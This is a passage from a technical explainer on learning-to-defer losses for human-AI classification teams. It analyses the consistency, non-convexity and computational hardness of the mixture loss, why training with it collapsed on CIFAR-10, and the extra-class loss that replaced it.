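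How much this matters depends on how uncertain the labels are. If the image determines the label, the entropy and the classifier's error rate are both zero, and the two rules agree. This is nearly true of a sharp photograph of a horse, but a chest X-ray can leave real doubt about pneumonia.

### Changing the price of a human error

No single weight $\beta$ on human errors would correct the scale for all images. With this weight, the minimiser would defer when $\beta\,e(x)\le H(x)$. For two classes, the $\beta$ needed for the right decision falls from 5.6 to 1.4 as classifier error rises, as the last column of the table shows.

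The base of the logarithm also affects when the system defers, because changing it rescales only the classifier's term in the mixture loss. In an ordinary classifier, changing the base rescales the whole loss and so doesn't matter. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy in the 90% example rises from 0.325 to 0.469, so the system would defer to even less accurate humans.

Mozannar and Sontag used a different loss for the human's answers when they tested the method of Madras and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Their simulated human guessed uniformly on classes it didn't know, which gives the correct class a probability of 1/10, so they assigned a loss of $\log 10\approx2.303$ to every wrong human answer and practically zero to every right one.

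This penalty can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose two of the ten classes have probability 0.5 each and the human errs 40% of the time. The classifier errs at least 50% of the time, so the system should defer. But the average loss is $\log2=0.693$ for keeping the case and $0.4\times2.303=0.921$ for deferring it. The minimiser therefore keeps the case, and its error rate is 10 percentage points higher than if it deferred. The system would defer only if the human's error rate were about 30% or less.

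When only two classes are plausible, this version still defers too readily if the top probability is above roughly 76%, and too reluctantly if it is below that. The penalty for deferring can't by itself explain the collapse on CIFAR-10, since deferring still incurred almost no loss on the classes the human knew.

Madras and colleagues assumed that the human provides probabilities, but Mozannar and Sontag remark that more information about the human wouldn't make the loss consistent. Take the earlier radiologist who knew the history of half the patients and was right on 98% of those and 70% of the rest, or 84% overall. Suppose there are two classes and the radiologist states exactly these confidence levels. The average log loss is then 0.098 with the history and 0.611 without it, which averages to 0.354. A classifier that is right 87% of the time has an average log loss of 0.386. The loss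 of Madras and colleagues is therefore lower if the system defers, even though the classifier is right more often. The gap between the rules is smaller than with the 0-1 error for the human because both terms are now log losses, but the loss still compares log losses rather than error rates.

Mozannar and Sontag note that the loss would be consistent if it used the 0-1 error for the classifier as well, but gradient descent could then no longer train the classifier. Their own replacement loss is both smooth and consistent.

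### When a perfect pair exists

Consistency guarantees little for a classifier that can represent only some functions. Mozannar and Sontag point out that even in ordinary two-class problems, minimising a convex surrogate over linear classifiers can produce an arbitrarily high error if the best linear classifier makes any mistakes. They therefore also consider realizable-consistency, a guarantee for limited models. It applies when some classifier and rejector in the chosen classes together have zero system error, and it requires that bringing the surrogate close enough to its minimum makes the system error arbitrarily small.

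The mixture loss has this property for model classes closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a model's scores by a positive number gives another model in the class. Linear models and the usual neural networks are closed in this way. The proof bounds the system error by the loss, then shows that the smallest possible loss is zero.

For the bound, consider a case the system gets wrong. If the classifier decided it, then $1-\pi$ is at least ½. Some wrong class also has at least as high a probability as the correct one, so $p_y\le$ ½ and the loss is at least $\tfrac12\log2\approx0.35$. If the human decided it, $\pi$ is at least ½ and the human was wrong, so the loss is at least 0.5. Every error therefore adds at least 0.35 to the total loss, which gives

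$$\text{system error}\;\le\;\frac{2}{\log2}\,L_{\text{MS}}\;\approx\;2.9\,L_{\text{MS}}.$$

(The published proof has a factor of 2, which is correct for base-2 logarithms. The conclusion is the same.)

Multiplying the perfect pair's classifier scores by $u$ and its rejector scores by $v$ changes none of its decisions, but as $u$ and $v$ grow, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. When the pair keeps a case, the classifier is right, so $-\log p_y$ shrinks to zero, as does the weight $\pi$ on the human's error. When it defers, the human is right, so only the classifier's term remains, and its weight $1-\pi$ shrinks to zero.

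Suppose the deferral score leads by 1 on a case the human gets right, while the classifier scores the wrong one of two classes higher by 1. The loss is the classifier's weight times its cross-entropy, $0.269\times1.313=0.35$. Multiplying all the scores by 10 makes the classifier more confidently wrong and raises its cross-entropy to about 10, but the classifier's weight falls to 0.000045, so the loss drops below 0.0005.

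The published proof multiplies all the scores by the same number. It is incomplete when deferred cases can lie arbitrarily close to the rejector's boundary, because their weight $1-\pi$ may fall too slowly to offset the growing cross-entropy. Letting $v$ grow much faster than $u$, which the theorem's conditions allow, completes the proof.

The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero, and any pair whose loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum has a system error of at most $2.9\,\delta$. This doesn't conflict with the inconsistency result. If a perfect pair exists, the label is certain on every case that pair keeps, so the entropy there is zero, and the human's error rate is zero on every case it defers. Comparing the two then leads to the right decisions. The comparison can lead to wrong decisions when the label is uncertain and the human is fallible on the same case.

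Few real teams meet the condition, because it requires a human who never errs on the deferred cases. The best team in the X-ray example has a system error of 7%, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The minimiser of the mixture loss in this example defers every case.

An experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in 2023 fits this division. They generated points, drew two random linear boundaries, and used one as the ideal classifier and the other as the ideal rejector. On the side to be deferred, the labels were coin flips that only the human knew. When a perfect linear pair existed, the mixture loss reached 99.2% accuracy in their results table, the highest of the seven methods. Their own new loss reached 97.9% and the consistent loss from 2020 reached 89.1%. On noisier data that no linear pair could fit perfectly, the mixture loss fell to 77.4%, while their new loss reached 87.9% and the 2020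 loss reached 82.8%. The noise may also have made the mixture loss harder to minimise, so the entropy rule may not be the only cause of the drop. The 99.2% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which states that every earlier method failed to come near zero error on such data.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that realizable-consistency and consistency are independent of each other. The mixture loss has only realizable-consistency. According to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the consistent losses from 2020 and 2022 are not realizable-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mohri, 2024) later introduced losses with both properties.

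### Why the loss isn't convex

Both theorems assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss, or gets close to it. This is easier to ensure when the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so gradient descent with suitable steps can approach the minimum from any starting point.

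With the rejector held fixed, the mixture loss is convex in the class scores, because cross-entropy is. It stops being convex when the rejector learns too. Take a single case with two classes that the human gets right, and let $s$ be the lead of the correct class's score over the other. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{a}}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-s}\big).$$

| | Deferral logit $a$ | Lead $s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
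| Defer, with a classifier that is wrong | 10 | −10 | 0.00045 |
| Keep, with a classifier that is right | −10 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| Halfway between | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The loss is not convex. A convex loss at the halfway point would be at most the average of the other two values, 0.00025, but the actual loss there is more than a thousand times larger. The system can get this case right by deferring it or by learning it, and at the halfway point it does neither.

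Training can avoid the hump for a single case by first improving the classifier while the human still decides. A classifier with little capacity, like the one in the two-group example, may not have that option. Mozannar and Sontag concede that it isn't clear how to minimise the loss efficiently.

### A perfect linear pair is hard to find

For linear models, a theorem that Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 makes it very unlikely that a better-designed loss could be convex and still find the perfect pair. The theorem covers two-class problems where the classifier and the rejector are both halfspaces, i.e. rules that answer 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Linear models matter in practice because they need fewer of the costly human answers, and because practitioners often leave a pretrained network unchanged and train only a final linear layer.

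Without deferral, if some halfspace classifies all the training points correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. With deferral, even when a perfect pair of halfspaces is guaranteed to exist, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a pair with a system error of at most $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$, unless NP = RP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a limited chance of missing a solution. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

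An error of one half is trivial to achieve, because a system that never defers and always gives the more common label is right at least half the time. So in the worst case, an efficient algorithm can't do noticeably better than a constant answer, even though a perfect pair exists.

The proof starts from an older problem, learning an intersection of two halfspaces. There, a point has the label 1 if two halfspaces $g_1$ and $g_2$ both answer 1, and the label 0 otherwise. The task is to recover such a pair from labelled points. Mozannar and colleagues turn this into a deferral problem by adding a human who always answers 0. They use $g_1$ as the classifier and let the rejector defer exactly when $g_2$ answers 0:

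| $g_1(x)$ | $g_2(x)$ | Label under the intersection | Who decides | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | classifier | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | classifier | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | human | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | human | 0 |

The team's answer matches the intersection's on every row. The translation also works in reverse, so any classifier and rejector make exactly as many errors as the corresponding two halfspaces. An efficient algorithm for deferral would therefore also learn intersections efficiently.

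That problem was already known to be hard. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits Blum and Rivest with proving that finding an exact fit is NP-hard, and Khot and Saket with proving the same for fits only slightly better than guessing. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019) notes that Khot and Saket's result also covers rules that combine any fixed number of halfspaces. The problem therefore remains hard when the classifier and rejector each combine a few halfspaces.

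The human in this proof is as simple as possible, like a radiologist who writes "no pneumonia" on every report. The human has no side information, and knowing the human's behaviour completely would not make the problem easier. The problem is hard because the algorithm must find two boundaries at once, and the rejector determines which cases the classifier must fit.

Mozannar and colleagues extend the hardness result to data that no pair fits perfectly. Even if some pair is right on 99% of the points, finding one that is right on noticeably more than half is hard in the worst case. The proof uses a human who is always wrong, so deferring never helps and the task reduces to fitting one halfspace to noisy labels, which is just as hard without deferral. Deferral therefore accounts for the hardness only when a perfect pair exists, because only then is the problem easy without deferral.

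This is also why the mixture loss's lack of convexity isn't simply a design flaw. If a loss were realizable-consistent and convex in all the scores of a linear pair, standard methods could get close to its minimum in polynomial time and so find a nearly perfect pair. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this would contradict their theorem. Their own realizable-consistent loss isn't jointly convex either.

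The theorem is a worst-case result that makes no assumptions about how the points are distributed, so it doesn't rule out success on ordinary data, including randomly generated data like theirs. It also applies only to algorithms that must return a pair of halfspaces. For algorithms that may return any kind of rule, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) reports that, without assumptions about the distribution, researchers knew of no polynomial-time method for intersections of two halfspaces and had no evidence that none exists. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for every distribution of points in $n$ dimensions, but its running time is about $2^{\sqrt n}$, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. With 10,000 features, that is on the order of $2^{100}$ steps or more, and the resulting rule may be only barely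 better than guessing.

The theorem applies to every efficient way of training a linear pair, including with the mixture loss, so it can't explain why one loss trains worse than another on the same data.

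## Why does training with the mixture loss fail in practice?

The claim that the mixture loss fails in practice rests mainly on two papers that each used it as a baseline for a new loss. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag trained a mixture system on CIFAR-10, and it never deferred. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues ran a similar test with a smaller network, and their mixture system got exactly the score the human would have gotten alone. A single cause is unlikely to explain both results.

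### The collapse on CIFAR-10

Mozannar and Sontag used all 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They simulated a human who always recognises the first $k$ of the ten classes and labels images from the other classes at random. With $k=7$, this human is right on 73% of images, which is all of the 70% in the known classes plus a tenth of the remaining 30%.

The classifier was a 28-layer WideResNet, a deep image network. The aim was to compare methods on equal terms rather than set records, so the network was fairly small and was trained without the usual data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). After 200 epochs (passes through the training data), it fit the training set perfectly. On its own, it classified 90.47% of the test images correctly.

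The mixture baseline is a re-implementation of the method of Madras and colleagues, with cross-entropy as the classifier's loss. The human's loss was practically zero for a correct answer and 2.303 for a wrong one. The table compares the baseline's system accuracy with that of the confidence method and two versions of the paper's own loss. In that loss, $\alpha$ is the weight of the classifier's term on cases the human gets right.

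| $k$ | Human alone | Mixture loss | Confidence method | Their loss, $\alpha=1$ | Their loss, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 90.40% | 90.47% | 90.41% | 90.92% |
| 5 | 55% | 90.40% | 92.52% | 93.40% | 93.66% |
| 7 | 73% | 90.40% | 95.50% | 96.49% | 97.11% |
| 8 | 82% | 94.48% | 97.35% | 97.30% | 98.25% |
| 9 | 91% | 95.09% | 98.05% | 97.70% | 99.00% |

The mixture system scored 90.40% for every $k$ from 1 to 7 because it almost never deferred. By $k=7$ it was more than five percentage points behind the confidence method, which trains its classifier without accounting for the human. At $k=10$, where the human is never wrong, the mixture system reached 100%.

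The scores for $k=8$ and $k=9$ come from the middle of training, around epoch 100. By epoch 200 those systems had stopped deferring too. At $k=9$, a system that never defers does slightly worse than the human alone.

By epoch 100, the gate had learned to keep most images from the classes where the human was unreliable, but it already kept many images that the human would certainly have got right. At $k=8$ it kept 46.27% of the images, and the human was right on 98.81% of those it deferred. These two figures imply that it deferred about two thirds of the images in the eight classes the human knew, and less than 4% of those in the two classes the human guessed.

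### How the gate stops deferring

According to Mozannar and Sontag, the collapse occurs because the classifier's loss on the training images goes to zero during training, while the human's loss on each image stays the same. This makes it easier for the gate to learn to keep cases than to defer them.

The gradient for the gate's logit, $\pi(1-\pi)(\ell_{\text{hum}}-\ell)$, shows that this is only part of the story. On a class the human knows, $\ell_{\text{hum}}$ is practically zero. On a class the human guesses, nine answers in ten are wrong, so the average human loss is $0.9\times2.303=2.072$. For an undecided gate with $\pi=0.5$, the average gradients at three illustrative stages of training are:

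| Classifier's probability for the correct class | Classifier's loss | Gradient, known class | Gradient, guessed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (untrained) | 2.303 | −0.576 | −0.058 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | −0.089 | +0.429 |
| 0.99 (nearly memorised) | 0.010 | −0.003 | +0.516 |

A negative gradient makes deferring more likely. At the start, the gate moves towards deferring on every class, but ten times as strongly on the known ones. Later, the gradient has opposite signs for the known and guessed classes, as it should. In the last row, the push towards not deferring on the guessed classes is about 200 times as strong as the push towards deferring on the known ones.

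However, the gradient on a known class never becomes positive. If each image had its own logit, gradient descent would never make the gate less likely to defer an image from a class the human knows. The collapse has to come from the images sharing one set of weights, which lets a strong push towards keeping the guessed classes lower the logit on the known classes as well. Images from the known classes counteract this while the classifier still makes mistakes on them, but almost nothing does once it has memorised them. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, may also have helped to erase the distinction between the two kinds of class. Mozannar and Sontag used weight decay but didn't measure its effect or that of the shared weights.

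A rough calculation supports this account. Suppose the gate can't tell the classes apart and has a single logit for all images. Its average gradient is then proportional to

$$2.072\times\frac{10-k}{10}-\ell.$$

This becomes positive, which favours keeping, once the classifier's average loss $\ell$ falls below 1.04 at $k=5$, 0.62 at $k=7$, 0.41 at $k=8$ and 0.21 at $k=9$. It never becomes positive at $k=10$. So the more classes the human knows, the longer the gate should continue deferring. This matches the results, since only the systems with $k=8$ and $k=9$ were still deferring usefully halfway through, and the $k=10$ system never collapsed. The exact thresholds are unreliable, because a WideResNet can tell the classes apart.

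### Memorised training data

When the classifier has memorised the training set, the mixture loss is practically zero both for a system that never defers and for one that defers exactly the classes the human knows. Minimising the training loss therefore doesn't favour either system, although they perform very differently on new images. At $k=7$, the system that never defers has a system error of 9.6%, while the one that defers would have an error of about 3%, because its classifier would decide only three of the ten classes.

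If memorisation is the cause, deferral should be most useful in the middle of training and should disappear as the fit becomes perfect, as it did at $k=8$ and $k=9$. The problem should also be worst for networks large enough to memorise their data. That could be why Wilder and colleagues got good results on Galaxy Zoo, where their networks had only one or two layers.

The 2020 test on 200 randomly generated problems fits this prediction. With 1,000 training points and flat boundaries, the classifier usually can't memorise the labels, and the mixture loss didn't collapse. Its system accuracy averaged 2.01 points below that of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 4.06. (The middle of that interval is 2.10, so one of the printed figures may be a typo.) Mozannar and Sontag reported their own loss at the best of three values of $\alpha$, which may have widened the gap slightly.

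The confidence method was 6.39 points behind in the same test, so the mixture loss beat it by more than four points. Mozannar and colleagues later cited the 2020 paper as showing that the mixture loss does worse than simple baselines, which is true of the paper's CIFAR-10 test but not of this one.

Memorisation alone can't explain the failure, because Mozannar and Sontag trained the same network with their loss for the same 200 epochs and it kept deferring. Their loss has a separate term that raises the deferral score on every case the human gets right, however small the classifier's loss is. The confidence method also learns about the human separately. In the mixture loss, the gate learns only from the difference between the classifier's loss and the human's, and memorisation removes that difference on the known classes.

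### Inconsistency predicts a different failure

The mixture loss does not match the misclassification error, but this mismatch doesn't explain the collapse. Mozannar and Sontag discuss the collapse under the heading of consistency, and in the slides for their conference talk they attribute it to the mismatch.

With unlimited data, the system can't memorise a finite training set, and we can work out what the exact minimiser of the loss would do with this simulated human. On a class the human knows, the minimiser defers, because deferring has practically no loss, while keeping the case has a loss equal to the entropy of the label, which can't be negative. On a class the human guesses, deferring has an average loss of 2.072. Most CIFAR-10 photographs leave little doubt about the label, so the entropy is far lower and the minimiser keeps the case. The minimiser would therefore make the right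 decision on nearly every image for every $k$, so reaching it can't be why the trained system failed. If the loss used the human's 0-1 error, the minimiser could only have erred by deferring too much.

The table's other columns are further evidence. Mozannar and Sontag say their loss is consistent only at $\alpha=1$, yet the inconsistent version with $\alpha=0.5$ was more accurate for every $k$ from 1 to 9. That version may not be better in general, because it suited a human who was either perfect or guessing, but its accuracy shows that an inconsistent loss can train well on these data.

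### Did the optimiser get stuck?

Mozannar and colleagues gave a different reason in 2023, which is that the mixture loss is hard to optimise. Because the loss isn't convex, gradient descent could get stuck at a poor pair of classifier and gate. If it did, the training loss would stay well above its minimum.

On CIFAR-10 in 2020, by contrast, the classifier's training loss went to zero and the gate sent every case to the classifier, so the mixture loss on the training images must have been close to zero too. Since that loss can't go below zero, the optimiser had found a minimum. Training failed because this minimum worked badly on new images.

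The halfspace experiment of Mozannar and colleagues is a better test of optimisation. When a perfect linear pair exists, the minimiser of the mixture loss is such a pair, so a poor result would suggest a problem with the optimiser or too little training data. In the version they describe in most detail, the data had 30 dimensions, and the human was wrong on 30% of the cases that should be kept and on none of the cases that should be deferred.

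The paper's text and its results table are inconsistent about whether the mixture loss failed on such data. The table gives 99.2% for the mixture loss and 87.0% to 91.8% for the five other older methods, so if it is right, there was no failure to explain. If the text is right, optimisation is the most likely cause. A non-convex loss can still train well here, since Mozannar and colleagues report that gradient descent with their own non-convex loss reached zero training error.

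The noisy version of the experiment is stronger evidence of an optimisation problem. The mixture loss scored only 77.4% there, below the 83.6% of the confidence method. The paper gives one set of noise levels for data of this kind:

| | Cases to keep | Cases to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier's error | 5% | 50% |
| Human's error | 40% | 10% |
| Entropy of the label | 0.199 | 0.693 |
| Decision by the entropy rule | keep | defer |

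The last two rows are calculations from those levels. The entropy rule gives the right decision on both sides, so the exact minimiser of the 0-1 version would get 92.5% of cases right if the two sides are equally large. This agrees with the paper's figure of 7.5% for the lowest possible error. Sending every case to the human would get 75% right, barely below what the mixture loss achieved.

So if the table's score comes from data with these noise levels, inconsistency can't explain it. A stuck optimiser is a more plausible explanation than memorisation, since a linear model usually can't fit 1,000 noisy labels in a few dozen dimensions. The restriction to linear models may also have contributed, because the exact minimiser gives every kept case the same 95% confidence, which a linear classifier can't do.

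### The opposite failure on the same photographs

Mozannar and colleagues ran another CIFAR-10 experiment with the same kind of simulated human, but replaced the 28-layer network with a simple three-layer one. They trained it for 100 epochs, measured the system's accuracy on validation data after each epoch, and kept the most accurate version.

With a human who knew five classes, the mixture loss had the lowest accuracy, at 55.0%. The confidence method was next at 62.1%, while the 2020 loss reached 78.5% and the new loss 79.5%. The human alone also scored 55%, so the system most likely deferred every case, the opposite of what happened in 2020.

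Memorisation can't explain this, because it makes the gate keep cases rather than defer them to the expert. It also takes time, so if the system had been good early in training and collapsed later, picking the best epoch should have recovered the earlier, better version.

The human's loss may be the reason. The appendix of the 2023 paper explains how Mozannar and colleagues implemented the other baselines but not the mixture loss. Suppose they used the human's 0-1 error, as in the multiclass loss from 2020. A wrong answer then has a loss of 1 instead of 2.303, and the human's average loss on a guessed class is 0.9 instead of 2.072. For an untrained classifier and an undecided gate, the gradient on a guessed class is

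$$0.25\times(0.9-2.303)=-0.351,$$

about six times as strong a push towards the human as the −0.058 in the earlier test. The gate would start by moving firmly towards the human on all ten classes. The classifier, whose updates have the weight $1-\pi$, would then learn more slowly, and the gate would not turn back on the guessed classes until the classifier's loss there fell below 0.9.

In that case the inconsistency and the lack of convexity would both matter. A classifier with a loss of 0.9 is typically far more accurate than a human who guesses among ten classes, so the threshold is in the wrong place, as we would expect from the entropy result. A gate that defers too early also leaves the classifier little chance to reach that threshold. It is hard to judge how strong this second effect was, because the optimiser in this test, Adam, adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its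 gradients, which partly cancels a reduction that affects all the gradients equally.

This remains a guess until someone checks the code, which Mozannar and colleagues released.

### The stopped gradient and other details

In the 2020 baseline, the classifier seems to have trained independently of the gate, which Mozannar and Sontag attribute to the stopped gradient. Their mixture system scored 90.40% when it never deferred, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's 90.47%.

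The confidence method also trains its classifier independently, yet it gained five points from deferring at $k=7$, so independent training alone doesn't make a gate stop deferring.

Dropping the weight $1-\pi$ from the classifier's updates may have made the collapse more likely, though. With the weight, the classifier would have learned the known classes more slowly while the gate was deferring them, and its remaining loss on them would have kept pushing the gate towards the human. Mozannar and Sontag report no run with this weight, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the collapse. It could also have caused the opposite failure, in which the gate defers everything, as may have happened in 2023.

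The 2020 baseline also had ten classes instead of the original method's two, and its human gave only labels. Mozannar and Sontag were unsure how the original's deferral penalty worked. Their results are therefore evidence about one reconstruction of the method.

The missing probabilities probably made little difference. A human who reported honest probabilities would give the correct label a probability of 1 on a known class and 0.1 on a guessed class. The average loss on the guessed classes would rise from 2.072 to 2.303, and the loss on the known classes would still be zero. The gate would have a slightly stronger incentive to keep cases. Mozannar and Sontag also tried training a network to predict the human's answers, which could have supplied probabilities for a real human, but this failed because the random answers made the labels too noisy.

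A larger limitation is that the simulated human is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest. This makes it easy to describe the right gate and to see the collapse. Real people are usually fairly good at most classes, so a gate that defers too little would lose less accuracy.

### Scores with real human answers

The 2023 benchmark also included datasets with answers from real people. On most of them the mixture loss was a little worse than the best method. The table gives system accuracy for the mixture loss and for the best of the seven methods in each row.

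| Task | Mixture loss | Best method | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 66.3% | 68.2% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with crowdworkers' labels | 95.3% | 96.9% | 1.6 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 90.7% | 92.6% | 1.9 |
| Distorted photographs, noise level 80 | 90.4% | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Noise level 95 | 86.1% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| Noise level 110 | 76.1% | 80.9% | 4.8 |
| Noise level 125 | 60.4% | 75.6% | 15.2 |
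| X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.0 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.4% | 91.3% | 1.9 |

The gap is under two points in seven of the nine rows. The results table has no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise, though the mixture loss is never alone in first place. The 15-point gap on the most distorted photographs is too large to dismiss. This dataset has only about 1,200 images, 70% of them used for training, and Mozannar and colleagues trained only the last layer of an existing network. We can't tell from the score alone whether the system deferred too many cases or too few.

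These tasks are also a weak test of learned deferral. On the tweets and on the three highest noise levels, the best method was a single threshold on the classifier's confidence, which does not model where the human errs. On pneumothorax, four of the seven methods, including the mixture loss, had exactly the same score, so they may all have ended up with the same trivial policy.

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark put the triage method of Okati and colleagues at a disadvantage, because that method requires probabilities from the human and received only labels. The mixture loss of Madras and colleagues also requires probabilities, and it scored slightly higher than the triage method in the first six rows of the table.

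### Was the blended loss tested?

All of these results concern the weighted sum of two losses. The 2023 benchmark also includes the new loss of Mozannar and colleagues, which has the same form as the blended loss of Wilder and colleagues apart from a constant factor. The new loss scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on the halfspace data with a perfect pair, but over ten points higher on the noisy halfspace data and over 24 points higher on CIFAR-10 with a human who knew five classes.

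Across all the simulated humans on CIFAR-10, the new loss beat the second-best method by 0.8 points on average and by up to 2.8. So blending the predictions before taking the logarithm can produce good results on the data where the weighted sum did worst.

The comparison isn't a clean test of blending. Mozannar and colleagues added an ordinary cross-entropy term for the classifier, tuned its weight on validation data, and tuned the threshold for deferring. Their deferral score also competes directly with the class scores, whereas Wilder and colleagues have a separate gate. A footnote in the 2023 paper gives the version with a separate gate, which is the blended loss with the human's answer as a hard label and no query cost. Mozannar and colleagues found it did worse than the version they adopted, but they give no figures. They also deferred whenever the gate's logit was positive, instead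 of using Wilder and colleagues' run-time rule.

Neither paper reports a run of the blended loss on the large network that memorised its data, but the gradients suggest that it would be at risk there too. When the human is right and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, an undecided gate has a gradient of −0.0025 under the blended loss, almost the same as under the weighted sum. On a class where the human guesses, the gradient averages +0.45. The push to defer the known classes again almost disappears, while the push to keep the others remains strong.

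### Possible repairs

Mozannar and Sontag suggested training the classifier and the gate on different sets of data, but they didn't test this. It would address memorisation because the gate would learn from images the classifier hasn't trained on, where the classifier's loss reflects how it will do on new images.

Suppose that loss averages 0.4. For an undecided gate, the gradient is then −0.10 on a known class and +0.42 on a guessed one. The gradient towards deferring on known classes is 40 times as large as it was when the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.99, and it doesn't shrink as the classifier memorises its own training set.

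With the weighted sum, the split can also reduce the number of human answers needed. If the gate sees only the image, the classifier's update is $(1-\pi)\nabla\ell$, which doesn't contain the human's answer, so only the gate's share of the data would need human answers. The classifier could learn from all the other labelled images. But the gate and the classifier would each have less data than if both trained on everything, and separate data wouldn't help if the gate defers everything before the classifier has learned anything.

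Stopping early is another option, since the best mixture systems at $k=8$ and $k=9$ came from the middle of training. Mozannar and Sontag write that early stopping made no difference in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but they are presumably referring to the other methods. Even the best checkpoint at $k=8$, however, reached only 94.48%, almost three points below the confidence method. In the 2023 test on CIFAR-10, the mixture loss reached only 55% even at its best epoch.

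Mozannar and Sontag also suggested treating the choice between classifier and human as a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each possible decision has its own cost, and training with the loss they had developed for such problems.

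## What replaced the mixture loss, and what does the replacement get wrong?

In the mixture loss, the gate learns only from the difference between the classifier's loss and the human's. During training, this difference can vanish or push the gate in the wrong direction. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a loss that treats "defer" as one more class, so the gate learns about the human directly.

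### Deferring as an extra class

The network outputs a score $g_k(x)$ for each of the $K$ classes and one more, $g_\perp(x)$, for deferring. The usual exponential formula turns all $K+1$ scores into shares that sum to one. Let $\tilde p_k$ be the share of class $k$ and $\pi$ the share of deferring. The loss for a single case is

$$L_{\text{extra}}=-\log\tilde p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log\pi.$$

If the human got the case wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with one additional wrong class. If the human got it right, the correct label and "defer" both count as right answers, and training raises both scores. After training, the system defers when the defer score $g_\perp$ is at least as large as every class score.

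Mozannar and Sontag derived the formula from a more general one for cost-sensitive learning, which assigns a cost to every possible action. The general formula weights each action's $-\log$ share by the difference between the highest cost and that action's cost. With costs of 0 and 1, the weights are 1 for the correct label, 1 for deferring to a human who is right, and 0 for everything else. Unlike the mixture loss, this loss is convex in the scores. It also settled a question that Ni and colleagues had left open, since no consistent loss of this kind was known for rejection with more than two classes.

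The minimiser is easy to find if we separate the decision to defer from the choice of class. The classifier's own probabilities are $p_k=\tilde p_k/(1-\pi)$, so

$$L_{\text{extra}}=-\log p_y\;-\;\log(1-\pi)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log\pi.$$

Write $b=P(m=y\mid x)$ for the human's chance of being right. Averaged over the labels and answers that can occur with $x$, the first term is smallest at $p_k=\eta_k$, as in ordinary classification. The other two average to $-\log(1-\pi)-b\log\pi$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/(1-\pi)=b/\pi$, and therefore

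$$\pi=\frac{b}{1+b},\qquad \tilde p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+b}.$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when $b\ge\max_k\eta_k$. That is the optimal rule, so the loss is consistent.

In the X-ray example, the minimiser of the mixture loss deferred every case and the team was right 87% of the time. The new loss gives these shares:

| | Likelier class | Other class | Defer | Decision |
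|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases (0.95 and 0.05, human 0.85) | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0.459 | keep |
| Rare cases (0.70 and 0.30, human 0.90) | 0.368 | 0.158 | 0.474 | defer |

Both decisions are right, and the team reaches 93%.

Unlike the mixture loss, the extra-class loss doesn't let the classifier neglect the cases that go to the human. In the separated formula, the classifier's term, $-\log p_y$, has full weight on every case, however likely the system is to defer it, whereas the mixture loss gives that term the weight $1-\pi$. With the extra-class loss, the human's answers affect the classifier only because the classifier and the deferral score share network weights.

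### A weight on the human's correct cases

To encourage specialisation, Mozannar and Sontag multiply the first term of $L_{\text{extra}}$ by $\alpha$ on the cases the human gets right. With $\alpha$ below 1, the classifier concentrates on the human's mistakes.

The two-group example shows the effect. If the classifier gives a 50–50 answer on the group it doesn't fit, the average loss at $\alpha=1$ is 1.65 when it fits A and 1.75 when it fits B. Minimizing the loss therefore favors fitting A, the wrong group, and the team stays at 84%. At $\alpha=0$ the values are 0.38 and 0.30, so minimizing the loss correctly favors B. The switch happens at $\alpha\approx0.44$. The result agrees with the earlier test on randomly generated problems, where only $\alpha=0$ beat the confidence method.

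The weight also breaks consistency, as Mozannar and Sontag state without proof. If the human is equally reliable on every class, the minimiser now compares $b$ with $\max_k\eta_k\,(1-(1-\alpha)b)$. The human's accuracy enters on both sides, and the threshold for deferring moves:

| $\alpha$ | Defers if the human is right at least this often, classifier right 95% | Classifier right 70% |
|---|---|---|
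| 0 | 49% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 52% |
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 1.5 | never | never |

The predicted class can also change. Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, and the human recognises half of the first class and none of the second. At $\alpha=0.5$, the weight of the first class drops to $0.52-0.5\times0.26=0.39$ while the second stays at 0.48, so the system predicts the less likely class.

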